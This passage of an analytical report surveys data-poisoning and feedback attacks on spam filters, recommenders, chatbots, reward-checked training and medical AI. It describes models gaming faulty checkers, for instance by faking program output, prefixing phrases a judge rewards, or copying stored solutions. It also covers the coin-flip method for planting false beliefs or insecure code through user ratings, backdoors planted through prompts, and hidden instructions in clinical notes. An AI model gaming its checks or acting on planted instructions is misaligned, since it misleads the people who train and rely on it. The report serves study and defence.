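If each account is limited to 10 reports, the same spammer can place only 10,000 and would need 100,000 accounts to get back to a million. Attackers can buy accounts on black markets, which Bursztein thinks such limits help to create, so a cap makes an attack more expensive but not impossible.

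The second defence is to run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and compare the results. The third is to keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before release. Both should catch a filter that suddenly lets ordinary spam through, but they are less useful for faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had similar checks in 2025, and the flattering GPT-4o update passed them because none measured flattery.

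Users can also aim false feedback at someone else. Bursztein describes how a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, and how criminals discuss using Google's reporting systems to get rid of competitors. He advises companies never to penalise anyone based on user reports alone.

### Fake ratings

Sellers have a reason to manipulate recommendation systems, since they want their products at the top of people's lists. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes a common method. The attacker creates fake users who rate the target item highly and also rate other items chosen to strengthen the effect. Researchers measure success by the hit ratio, the share of normal users whose top recommendations include the target item.

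*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) tested a similar attack on systems that use neural networks. When the fake users didn't automatically rate the target, all the attacks became much weaker and the older methods stopped working. The paper's own method still increased the hit ratio "by 1.6 times" when the attacker added 5 per cent fake users.

That is a large relative gain, but it may be small in absolute terms. If 2 users in 1,000 would have seen the item anyway, about 3 or 5 would see it after the attack, depending on whether "by 1.6 times" means 1.6 times as many or 1.6 times more. An attacker would also need 5 million fake users to make up 5 per cent of a service with 100 million. These studies express fake users as a share of all users, which alone doesn't show whether a fixed number of them would have the same effect on a much larger service.

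Some systems don't need ratings. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks* (2017) examines systems that recommend items people often visit together, as YouTube and Amazon probably did. An attacker can repeatedly visit a popular video and then the target until the system links them. The researchers tried this on YouTube and checked the results after two or three days. They suggest showing rounded view counts, such as "2000+" instead of 3,827, so that attackers can't as easily calculate how many fake visits they need.

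### Flip a coin

A chatbot's users have less control than a hostile annotator, because they can rate only what the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer for heads and a false one for tails, then clicks thumbs-up when the false one appears. In one test, the false answer described the "wag", an invented animal from the African jungle that likes apples.

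The coin matters because a rating changes the model most when it could have given either answer. If it never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would change little. Given the instruction, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, did so 47 per cent of the time. The team didn't train GPT-5 on the results.

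They simulated the next stage with another open model, Zephyr-7B-beta. In the standard setup, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection. They used KTO, a training method similar to DPO that learns from individual likes and dislikes rather than pairs of answers. They then asked the model about the same subjects without mentioning a coin, both as a choice between two statements and as an open question.

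| What the attacker planted | Poisoned choice, two options | Poisoned answer, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% to 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model had chosen the false statement about the invented animal 5 per cent of the time and the false news 34 per cent of the time. The higher figure, 65 per cent, came from adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip instruction.

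These results are less alarming than they look. Guessing between two statements gives 50 per cent, so a score of 51 may mean only that the model had lost confidence in the right answer. When the team asked open questions, as real users do, the model gave its old answers about the animal and the news even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, at 11 per cent when the model chose between two statements and 5 per cent for open questions, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

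The insecure code is more worrying. The poisoned model wrote programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. According to the team, the model could already write such programs both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only had to shift it from the safe way to the unsafe one. That is easier than teaching it about a new animal. Flattery also fits this explanation, since GPT-4o could presumably flatter people long before the update.

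As with poisoned web text, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues offer the explanation also given for web text, that unrelated examples don't cancel the poisoned ones.

### Limits, delay and rollback

If that is right, a large volume of honest feedback protects less than one might expect, at least against a narrow attack. It can still help, because honest users may rate answers on the attacker's chosen subject and so counteract the poisoned ratings. A company with far more ratings than it needs can also train on a random sample. If it uses 1 per cent, an attacker who wants 200 poisoned ratings in the training set has to submit about 20,000.

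Limiting the number of ratings per account helps less here than a similar limit does against spam, because this attack needs far fewer ratings. With a limit of 10 each, 20 accounts could get 200 ratings into the training data if the company used them all. Filtering out odd prompts might help more, since few honest users ask a chatbot to flip a coin and recite one of two dictated sentences, but an attacker could find a less conspicuous way to get the same result.

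Companies still use this kind of data, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. Asking users' permission before training on their chats protects their privacy but doesn't keep out an attacker, because an attacker will give permission.

These systems are easier to attack by trial and error because inputs affect them quickly. A spammer who sees within days that a trick has failed can try another, whereas someone who plants false web pages may wait a year for the next model. Bursztein therefore advises companies to give people who probe a filter as little response as possible, and to delay it. Waiting before retraining also delays feedback to attackers, and it gives staff time to notice a flood of suspicious reports. But a spam filter that learns slowly will also be slow to recognise new spam. Chatbots can wait longer between updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year,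 roughly one every ten weeks.

A short gap also helps the defender, because the last good version is recent and people still want to use it. OpenAI could replace the flattering model in about a day. If it had published the model's weights, it couldn't have replaced the copies that other people had downloaded.

Rollback works only after somebody notices the fault, and this one was easy for OpenAI's users to notice. They would have been much less likely to notice code that skips a security check, or a bias that grew slightly with each of five updates until the last good version was a year old. Rollback also restores only the model. The misleading ratings stay in the company's records, and the next version will be trained on them again unless somebody removes them or gives them less weight.

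## Models trained on answers that a program can check

Training GPT-4o on users' ratings went wrong because people can like a bad answer. Some systems are trained instead with a program that checks whether an answer is right. These systems rely least on human judgement, which ought to make them harder to corrupt. The most extreme example uses no human data.

### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an earlier program, AlphaGo, first learned the board game Go from databases of games. AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself, and adjusted its network towards moves that led to wins. It became stronger than the best earlier programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

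Publishing false games or bribing annotators cannot corrupt a system like AlphaZero, because it learns from neither published games nor human annotations. But the program that applies the rules and scores the result can still be wrong. If a bug made that program count stalemate, which is a draw, as a win for the player with no legal move, AlphaZero would learn to get itself stalemated, and more self-play would make it better at this. Its first match under the real rules would reveal the mistake.

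A saboteur inside the training system could do subtler damage. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reviews attacks on reinforcement learning in which the attacker picks the few moments that most influence training and alters only those. The researchers also planted their own backdoor, triggered by a printable pattern, in a small wheeled robot. These attacks require access to the training process, which an outsider can't get by posting on the web.

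### How a checkable reward works

Few jobs have rules as complete as those of chess, but language models can learn mathematics and programming in a similar way when a program checks their answers and rewards the correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the method with its model R1, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) recount in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In DeepSeek's method, GRPO, training then makes each answer more or less probable according to

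push = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes the two passing answers more likely, with a weight of 1.73 each, and the six others less likely, with a weight of 0.58 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

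A program that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that always answering "2" is right for 2.69 per cent of the problems in a widely used mathematics set, and that choosing at random among the ten most common answers scores 20.6 per cent. A single random guess among ten answers can be right at most 10 per cent of the time on average, so the second figure must be the share of problems whose correct answer is among the ten. Even so, a model that guesses many times at each problem would earn a fair number of rewards without doing any mathematics.

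Checkers also make mistakes. If a is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and r the share of right answers that it rejects, then right answers earn 1 − r on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − r

A checker that accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates, so it still rewards right answers much more often. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors merely slow learning as long as J is positive, but that the model learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

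Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76 per cent after training on correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were flipped, so the outcome also depends on some property of the model that the theory omits.

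### Gains from random rewards

A random reward goes to right and wrong answers equally often, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several useless or misleading rewards. Shao and colleagues give these gains on MATH-500:

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
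|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching an incorrect key | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but the effect rarely carried over to other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which tested logic puzzles, found that such rewards helped Llama on only two types of task.

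Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a word, typically to 20 per cent either way. A word with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, but the limit for a word at 90 per cent is 108 per cent, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing program code that it doesn't run, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent with random rewards.

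In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this, arguing that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

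The newest account, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), attributes the effect to the starting model and the prompt. In one test, the team gave random rewards for answers to meaningless strings of word fragments. The result differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

A low starting score may also have exaggerated the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a list of papers whose starting scores differ from official or standardised ones. Shao's own team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent. If that gain is nearly as large as the one from training on random rewards, the training probably taught the model very little mathematics.

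In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the row for incorrect keys. They checked Shao's "incorrect" answers with GPT-5 Pro and a second checking program, read samples by hand, and removed 16.4 per cent of the set, mostly because the answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised the same answer in another form. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers finished 9 points below one trained on correct answers, whereas Shao had found a gap of 5 points.

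Zhu and Kang go too far when they call the earlier findings invalid. Correct answers hidden in the answer key can't explain gains from rewards that ignore the key. Their own model also still improved a little on its starting point when it had one try at each problem. Their experiment does establish that training with a wrong key gives much worse results than training with a correct one, even for the model that became famous for not needing a correct key.

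### Errors that a model can exploit

Random errors are easier to deal with than predictable ones, because the model can't learn to produce them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied predictable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built one fault at a time into the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent.

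In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and then usually did the sum properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. In another version, the checker accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent.

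To explain the difference, the team calculated how strongly a correct checker would, on average, have reinforced or discouraged answers containing the word. "Certainly" tends to appear in good answers, so rewarding it does limited harm, but answers that pretend to run a program tend to be wrong. Rewarding such a harmful pattern makes the model collapse if the pattern is common at the start, while a rare one usually fades before the model can exploit it.

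The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the models would perform afterward. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every attempt was passing by about step 50 of 500, and learning stalled. The team then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This stricter checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

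Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less damage. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. The team could rescue a stalled model by using a correct checker at every tenth step, but had to use one at every second step to prevent a collapse.

These experiments used simple sums, small models and faults that the researchers had designed to be easy to exploit. Faults in real checkers are harder to exploit, and they differ with the kind of checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that fixed rules tend to reject right answers in an unexpected form, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained with such a judge began 94 per cent of its outputs with "Thought Process:", because the judge passed answers that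 opened that way. In another study, tests that passed some wrong programs raised the model's rewards during training but left its accuracy unchanged.

### Wrong keys and planted prompts

Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers added on purpose, but Zhu and Kang also looked for existing errors in BIRD, a widely used dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with the database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections to 600 random training examples, and another checked the corrections. They found mistakes in 372 examples, or 62 per cent.

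Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. That loss is surprisingly small, given that most of the original examples contained mistakes. The mistakes were scattered over different questions, so there was no single trick for the models to learn. A training method designed to compensate for such errors didn't consistently help.

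Models trained on answers that a program can check often get their practice problems from public collections that outsiders may be able to add to. The attack in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisons only the prompts to plant a backdoor that weakens a model's safety training. The paper reports almost no effect on training performance, so this backdoor, like others, would hardly show in tests of the intended task.

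A model can also pick up bad habits before it is trained on rewards, for instance from synthetic data that an earlier model produced. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models learned from worked solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within the first 100 steps of training on rewards.

### Tests that people write

People still have to write the tests that the program runs, and suppliers such as Mercor sell tests and rubrics along with expert answers. Training therefore still relies on human data as the standard for judging a model's answers. The best public evidence on how often such tests are wrong comes from two benchmarks, which are sets of problems for measuring models. Neither is a training set, so their error rates are only weak evidence of how often the tests used in training are wrong.

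SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 faults from real software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers looked at each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent:

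59.4% × 138 ≈ 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500

Most of the flawed tests checked for something that the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that a programmer could only have guessed, so valid fixes failed. Another problem description mentioned only one of three related faults, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer study. Using reviews by AI agents, a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. An independent auditor who checked the whole set reports in *SWE-Bench Pro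 is even worse* that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks can't be solved as written.

The programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change to their own project, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

Tests that are too loose do more harm in training than tests that are too strict, because they reward bad work, while strict tests mostly slow learning. OpenAI's engineers judged loose tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The audit of SWE-bench Verified could hardly have found such tests, since it covered problems on which a model often failed. A different study, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, searched for them directly. In 28.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled, its program found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. The figure was at least 25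 per cent for R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks that developers use for training.

A model can also pass a sound test without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that some models copied the official solution from a project's stored history. In training, copying the solution would have earned the full reward.

Even formal mathematics depends on people, because the program Lean can verify every step of a proof but not whether someone translated the original problem correctly into its language. An audit of five collections of translated problems, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, lists 4,833 possible defects. The auditors could prove 398 of them mechanically.

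### One checker for every answer

Rewarding answers that a program can check removes human opinion from the training signal, including the preference for flattery that skewed GPT-4o. It also prevents spam from diluting the data, because a sound checker gives gibberish no reward, no matter how much of it there is.

The same arrangement concentrates the risk. Like a faulty rubric, a faulty checker misjudges many attempts in the same way. Gupta and Joshi mention one that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 such problems, and that the model makes 16 attempts at each in each of three passes:

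1,000 × 16 × 3 = 48,000 attempts

The checker would accept the same error in all 48,000 problems, and no second check would catch it. Adding more problems of the same kind would only train the model on that error again. A saboteur could also tamper with checking software that several developers share, just as they could with the free tools for preference training.

Such a fault is easy to repair once someone has found it. In one study, correcting the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved rewards. In another, an automatic process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. A developer can run the corrected checker on stored answers to see which rewards were wrong, but if a model has already learned from those wrong rewards, the developer needs to train it further or return to an earlier version.

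## Medical AI: small data sets and hospital insiders

A program can rarely check a medical judgement the way it checks a sum. It can take a year to find out whether a shadow on a scan was an early cancer, so most medical models are trained on what doctors and nurses recorded at the time, including their mistakes.

Medical AI systems learn from very different kinds of data. A chatbot that answers questions about vaccines learned mostly from web text and medical papers. A program that suggests a drug dose may have learned from a table with one row for each of a few hundred patients. A program that reads X-rays may have learned from images that hospital staff took and labelled. The evidence on how to corrupt these systems comes from experiments rather than known attacks.

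### False articles in the Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Most of the Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, but a significant part comes from the open web, where nobody checks it.

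The New York University team chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They attacked ten topics in each field and kept the rest for comparison. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles on each attacked topic. According to NYU Langone, the university's hospital group, the misinformation the researchers explored included an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

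They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One learned from clean text, and in the other six the false articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the text. TechSpot describes these rates as shares of the text about the chosen topics. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that they are shares of everything the model read:

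0.5% × 31.4 billion = 157 million tokens

The false articles on one field total about 30 million tokens, so even at the lower rate, each article appeared about five times in a model's training data. The poisoned models produced more misinformation about the attacked topics. TechSpot reports that they also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The team also found an effect from a far smaller dose. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and replaced one million of them, or 0.001 per cent, with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This presumably means percentage points, because the team found the rise statistically significant after judging hundreds of passages by hand, and a change from, say, 10 to 10.5 per cent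 could hardly have been significant in a sample of that size. An increase of 4.8 points is about one more harmful answer in twenty, which is a much smaller fault than Tangermann suggests by saying that a model poisoned like this "falls apart".

The million tokens took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. For the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which learned from 2 trillion tokens, the team scaled this up:

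0.001% × 2 trillion = 20 million tokens, or about 40,000 articles

Writing these articles would cost less than $100. The team assumed that the number needed grows with the size of the training data, unlike the hidden-trigger result, where the number stayed at 250 documents. That assumption is reasonable here because a larger crawl also contains more accurate text about vaccines. The $100 doesn't cover getting the articles into a crawl, which the team suggests an attacker could do by hiding them in the invisible code of a web page.

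The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on standard medical tests, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from licensing exams for doctors. One reason is that these tests cover all of medicine, so few questions can have touched the attacked topics. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on such exams, which leaves little room for poisoning to lower their scores.

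Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They told a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it the most relevant of 23 million research abstracts to read before answering, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. But these were base models, which continue the text they are given, even when that text is a request to be careful. The researchers accept that a model trained to follow instructions might respond differently.

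### Checking answers against known facts

The team also built a program that checks finished answers from any model. GPT-4 breaks an answer into statements with three parts, such as "aspirin / may treat / fever". The program then looks for the nearest match to each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships drawn from PubMed, and flags statements that the graph doesn't contain.

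According to the abstract, this catches 91.9 per cent of harmful content. The supplement adds that 80.3 per cent of the flagged passages were harmful and that 78.1 per cent of all verdicts were right. These three figures are enough to work out how often the program raised a false alarm. If h is the harmful share of the test passages, then

missed harmful passages = 0.081 × h

false alarms = 0.919 × h × (0.197 / 0.803) = 0.225 × h

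Together the two kinds of error make up 21.9 per cent of all passages, so h is about 71 per cent. False alarms then make up 16 per cent of all passages and more than half of the harmless ones.

In ordinary use, most answers are harmless. If 50 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the program would catch 46 of them but also flag about 530 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of correct flags, was 85.7 per cent, but flagging every passage in the test would have scored 83 per cent. The idea is sound, since a database of facts doesn't share a poisoned model's errors, but a hospital that used this version as a filter would block most of its chatbot's answers.

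### Random errors and chosen ones

Two thousand false articles are a tiny fraction of billions of web pages, but a hospital's own data may cover fewer than 2,000 patients. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked programs that predict how much warfarin a patient needs. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose depends on the patient's genes and other medicines. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause severe bleeding.

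These programs used linear regression, which estimates the dose as a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Training picks the weights that make the squared errors on the training records as small as possible. The team took 1,400 records from a public set of about 5,700 and used a third of its data for training, which is about 467 patients. To control 8 per cent of such a training set, an attacker has to add about 40 invented patients:

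467 × 0.08 / 0.92 ≈ 41

At that rate, the predicted dose changed by at least 75 per cent for half of the patients. When 20 per cent of the training set was poisoned, the predicted dose from one type of regression changed by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients and at least 359 per cent for a tenth.

Careless record-keeping would not do this, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a program learns from 100 patients how the weekly dose rises with a single measurement, scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. Changing one patient's recorded dose by e milligrams moves the slope of the fitted line by

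change in slope = d × e / 100

where d is how far that patient's measurement lies from the average. A clerk who enters ten doses 10 milligrams too high or too low at random typically moves the slope by about 0.3, because the errors partly cancel and most of them fall on ordinary patients. An attacker picks the ten most unusual patients, who lie at least 1.5 from the average, then raises the doses of those above it and lowers the doses of those below. That moves the slope by at least 1.5. With ten times as many patients and ten times as many errors, the effect of the random errors shrinks to 0.1, while the effect of the chosen ones stays the same.

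Jagielski and colleagues went further than picking unusual patients. Their program starts with false records, retrains the dose predictor, measures the predictor's error on clean data, and adjusts each false record to increase that error. It repeats this until the error stops growing. Every value stays within the range found in real patients, so no single entry looks impossible. The attacker doesn't need the hospital's data, since false records designed on a similar set of patients worked about as well.

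Their defence, TRIM, relies on the fact that false records must lie far from the true pattern to do much damage. It fits the line, sets aside the records that fit worst, and repeats with the rest. In most tests, this brought the error to within 1 per cent of a clean model's. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested a related method on warfarin with 2 per cent of the data poisoned and found that it considerably reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable dose. In medicine, such a filter may also set aside the records of real patients whose rare genes make them fit the pattern poorly, and a correct dose matters most for these patients.

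Which kind of model performs best can also depend on whether the errors are random or deliberate. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared three simple classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits. In one test, 400 of the 8,000 training pictures were given random wrong labels. In the other, 400 pictures had a small white square added to a corner and were all labelled as zeros.

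| Model | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Accuracy, white squares | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees (100 in this case), so scattered errors hardly affect it. It was also the easiest model in the test to backdoor, so choosing a model that tolerates messy records does not protect a hospital against an attacker. However, the test made the attack easy because the marked corner is black in nearly every picture of a digit. The test also used at least 400 pictures each time, none of them medical.

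Few researchers have tested medical models that use tabular data. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 papers on the security of medical AI. Of these, 41 per cent dealt with diagnosis from images and about 2 per cent with predicting who will fall ill.

### How many scans?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise any of the main kinds of medical AI, however large the data set. In its opening example, an insider slips 250 altered images into a data set of a million, and a hospital network's software begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

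The best evidence that data-set size doesn't matter comes from language models. For images, Abtahi and colleagues rely mainly on experiments with CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday pictures such as dogs and lorries, along with some medical sets. They explain why size wouldn't matter by counting exposures. A developer typically runs through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in total, whether the data set is large or small. That count is correct, but it leaves out what the model learns from the clean samples.

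For an artificial mark that never appears on a normal scan, the rule may well hold as it does for text. A demographic group is a different kind of trigger, because the clean data contains correctly labelled cancers from the same group. Suppose that a tenth of a million scans come from the group and 1 per cent of those show an early cancer:

1,000,000 × 10% × 1% = 1,000 correctly labelled cancers

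If the insider adds 250 cancers labelled as healthy, four-fifths of the group's cancers still have the right label, and the model should still find most of them. With 10 million scans, only 2.4 per cent of the group's cancers would be mislabelled. In a set of 10,000 scans, the group has 10 early cancers, so 11 false labels would outnumber the correct ones. Abtahi and colleagues are right to worry about small, specialised collections, which they put at 10,000 to 50,000 images, but their lung cancer example uses a data set in which the attack would probably fail.

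They also describe eight attacks in detail and label them as projections, not incidents. They rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three, and reserve high confidence for scenarios directly supported by experiments relevant to health care.

In the most elaborate scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 fake patients, at $100 to $400 each, to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. The doctors' note-taking software records these symptoms, and the hospital later trains its diagnostic models on the notes. The attacker needs no access to any computer. But several hundred people would have to keep the secret for a year or more, and real patients with similar symptoms would add honest records that contradict the script. A single staff member with access to the records could corrupt them more cheaply.

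### Hospitals that train together

Hospitals could build larger data sets by pooling their patients' records, but privacy rules often restrict this. Federated learning lets them train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model, and starts another round.

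When hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, it is hard to trace a fault to its source. The server's operator never sees patient records, only the updates, which are long lists of numbers that differ even between honest hospitals because their patients differ. Privacy protocols may also prevent the operator from examining any one hospital's update. The server averages the updates, so each hospital receives a model shaped by every hospital's data, including the mistakes in it.

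The average also limits what one hospital can do. Suppose that 49 of 50 hospitals want to raise one of the model's numbers by 1 and a compromised one wants to lower it by 1. The average is 48 / 50 = 0.96, so the bad update hardly matters. But an attacker who controls the hospital's software can alter the update itself and send −99:

(49 − 99) / 50 = −1

A single hospital has now reversed the result. A server can prevent this by shrinking any update above a fixed size. With a limit of 1, the average returns to 0.96.

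*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research has exaggerated the danger. Earlier studies of attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy let the attacker control 20 to 50 per cent of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. When the attacker controlled a realistic share, the team found that plain averaging of participants' updates was fairly robust, and that simple defences, such as limiting the size of updates, worked about as well as complicated ones. For networks of up to 100 institutions, such as hospitals or banks, they report that corrupted data had no effect, even with plain averaging.

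Their reassurance about altered updates is weaker because it rests on argument rather than experiment. They consider such attacks unlikely among institutions with signed contracts and professionally maintained software. But Chang and colleagues note that many hospitals still use Windows XP or servers without current security updates. One compromised hospital among 50 is 2 per cent of the participants, 20 times the largest compromised share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic among phones.

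They also tested only attempts to make a model worse at everything. Abtahi and colleagues worry about a narrower attack, in which one hospital trains the shared model to misread a rare cancer. They cite simulations in which a single malicious participant with 250 poisoned samples planted a backdoor that worked at least 60 per cent of the time, though in a language model. Chang and colleagues mention a successful attack on a federated model that looks for abnormalities in endoscopy images. The two sides don't contradict each other, because averaging gives much less protection when only a few hospitals have relevant cases than when all of them do. If one specialist centre treats 60 of a network's 100 patients with a rare cancer, its labels could outweigh all the others' even after the server has limited the size of its updates.

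### Who can reach the records

Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add poisoned samples during their normal work. Chang and colleagues assume that doctors and nurses have much less power, and can usually only submit cases to a finished model and see its answers. Both can be right, depending on how the model is trained. Staff can't corrupt a product that a manufacturer trained elsewhere and never updates with the hospital's data. But if the hospital trains its own model, or sends its records back to the manufacturer for the next version, everyone who enters or labels those records has some influence on the model.

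Most of the motives Chang and colleagues describe are money or personal advantage. A patient might exaggerate symptoms to move up a waiting list for surgery or hide them to avoid stigma. Insurers may have the most to gain from changing a model's output, but they have little access and would need an insider's help.

Fraud is the best documented of these. Chang and colleagues cite a US case with 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors or other medical professionals, and losses of $1.6 billion. A common method is phantom billing, in which a clinic charges for treatment the patient never received. These clinics want payment and probably never think about AI, but a model trained on billing records would learn from treatments that didn't happen. The false records also follow a pattern, because a dishonest clinic repeats whatever pays well. This kind of corruption is probably far more common than sabotage.

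A saboteur inside a hospital may not bother with training data, because someone who can edit a patient's notes can already try hiding instructions in them for a chatbot to read. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that hidden instructions in a clinical note or web page can change the behaviour of a chatbot that reads them, and describes this as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents.

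### What doctors would notice

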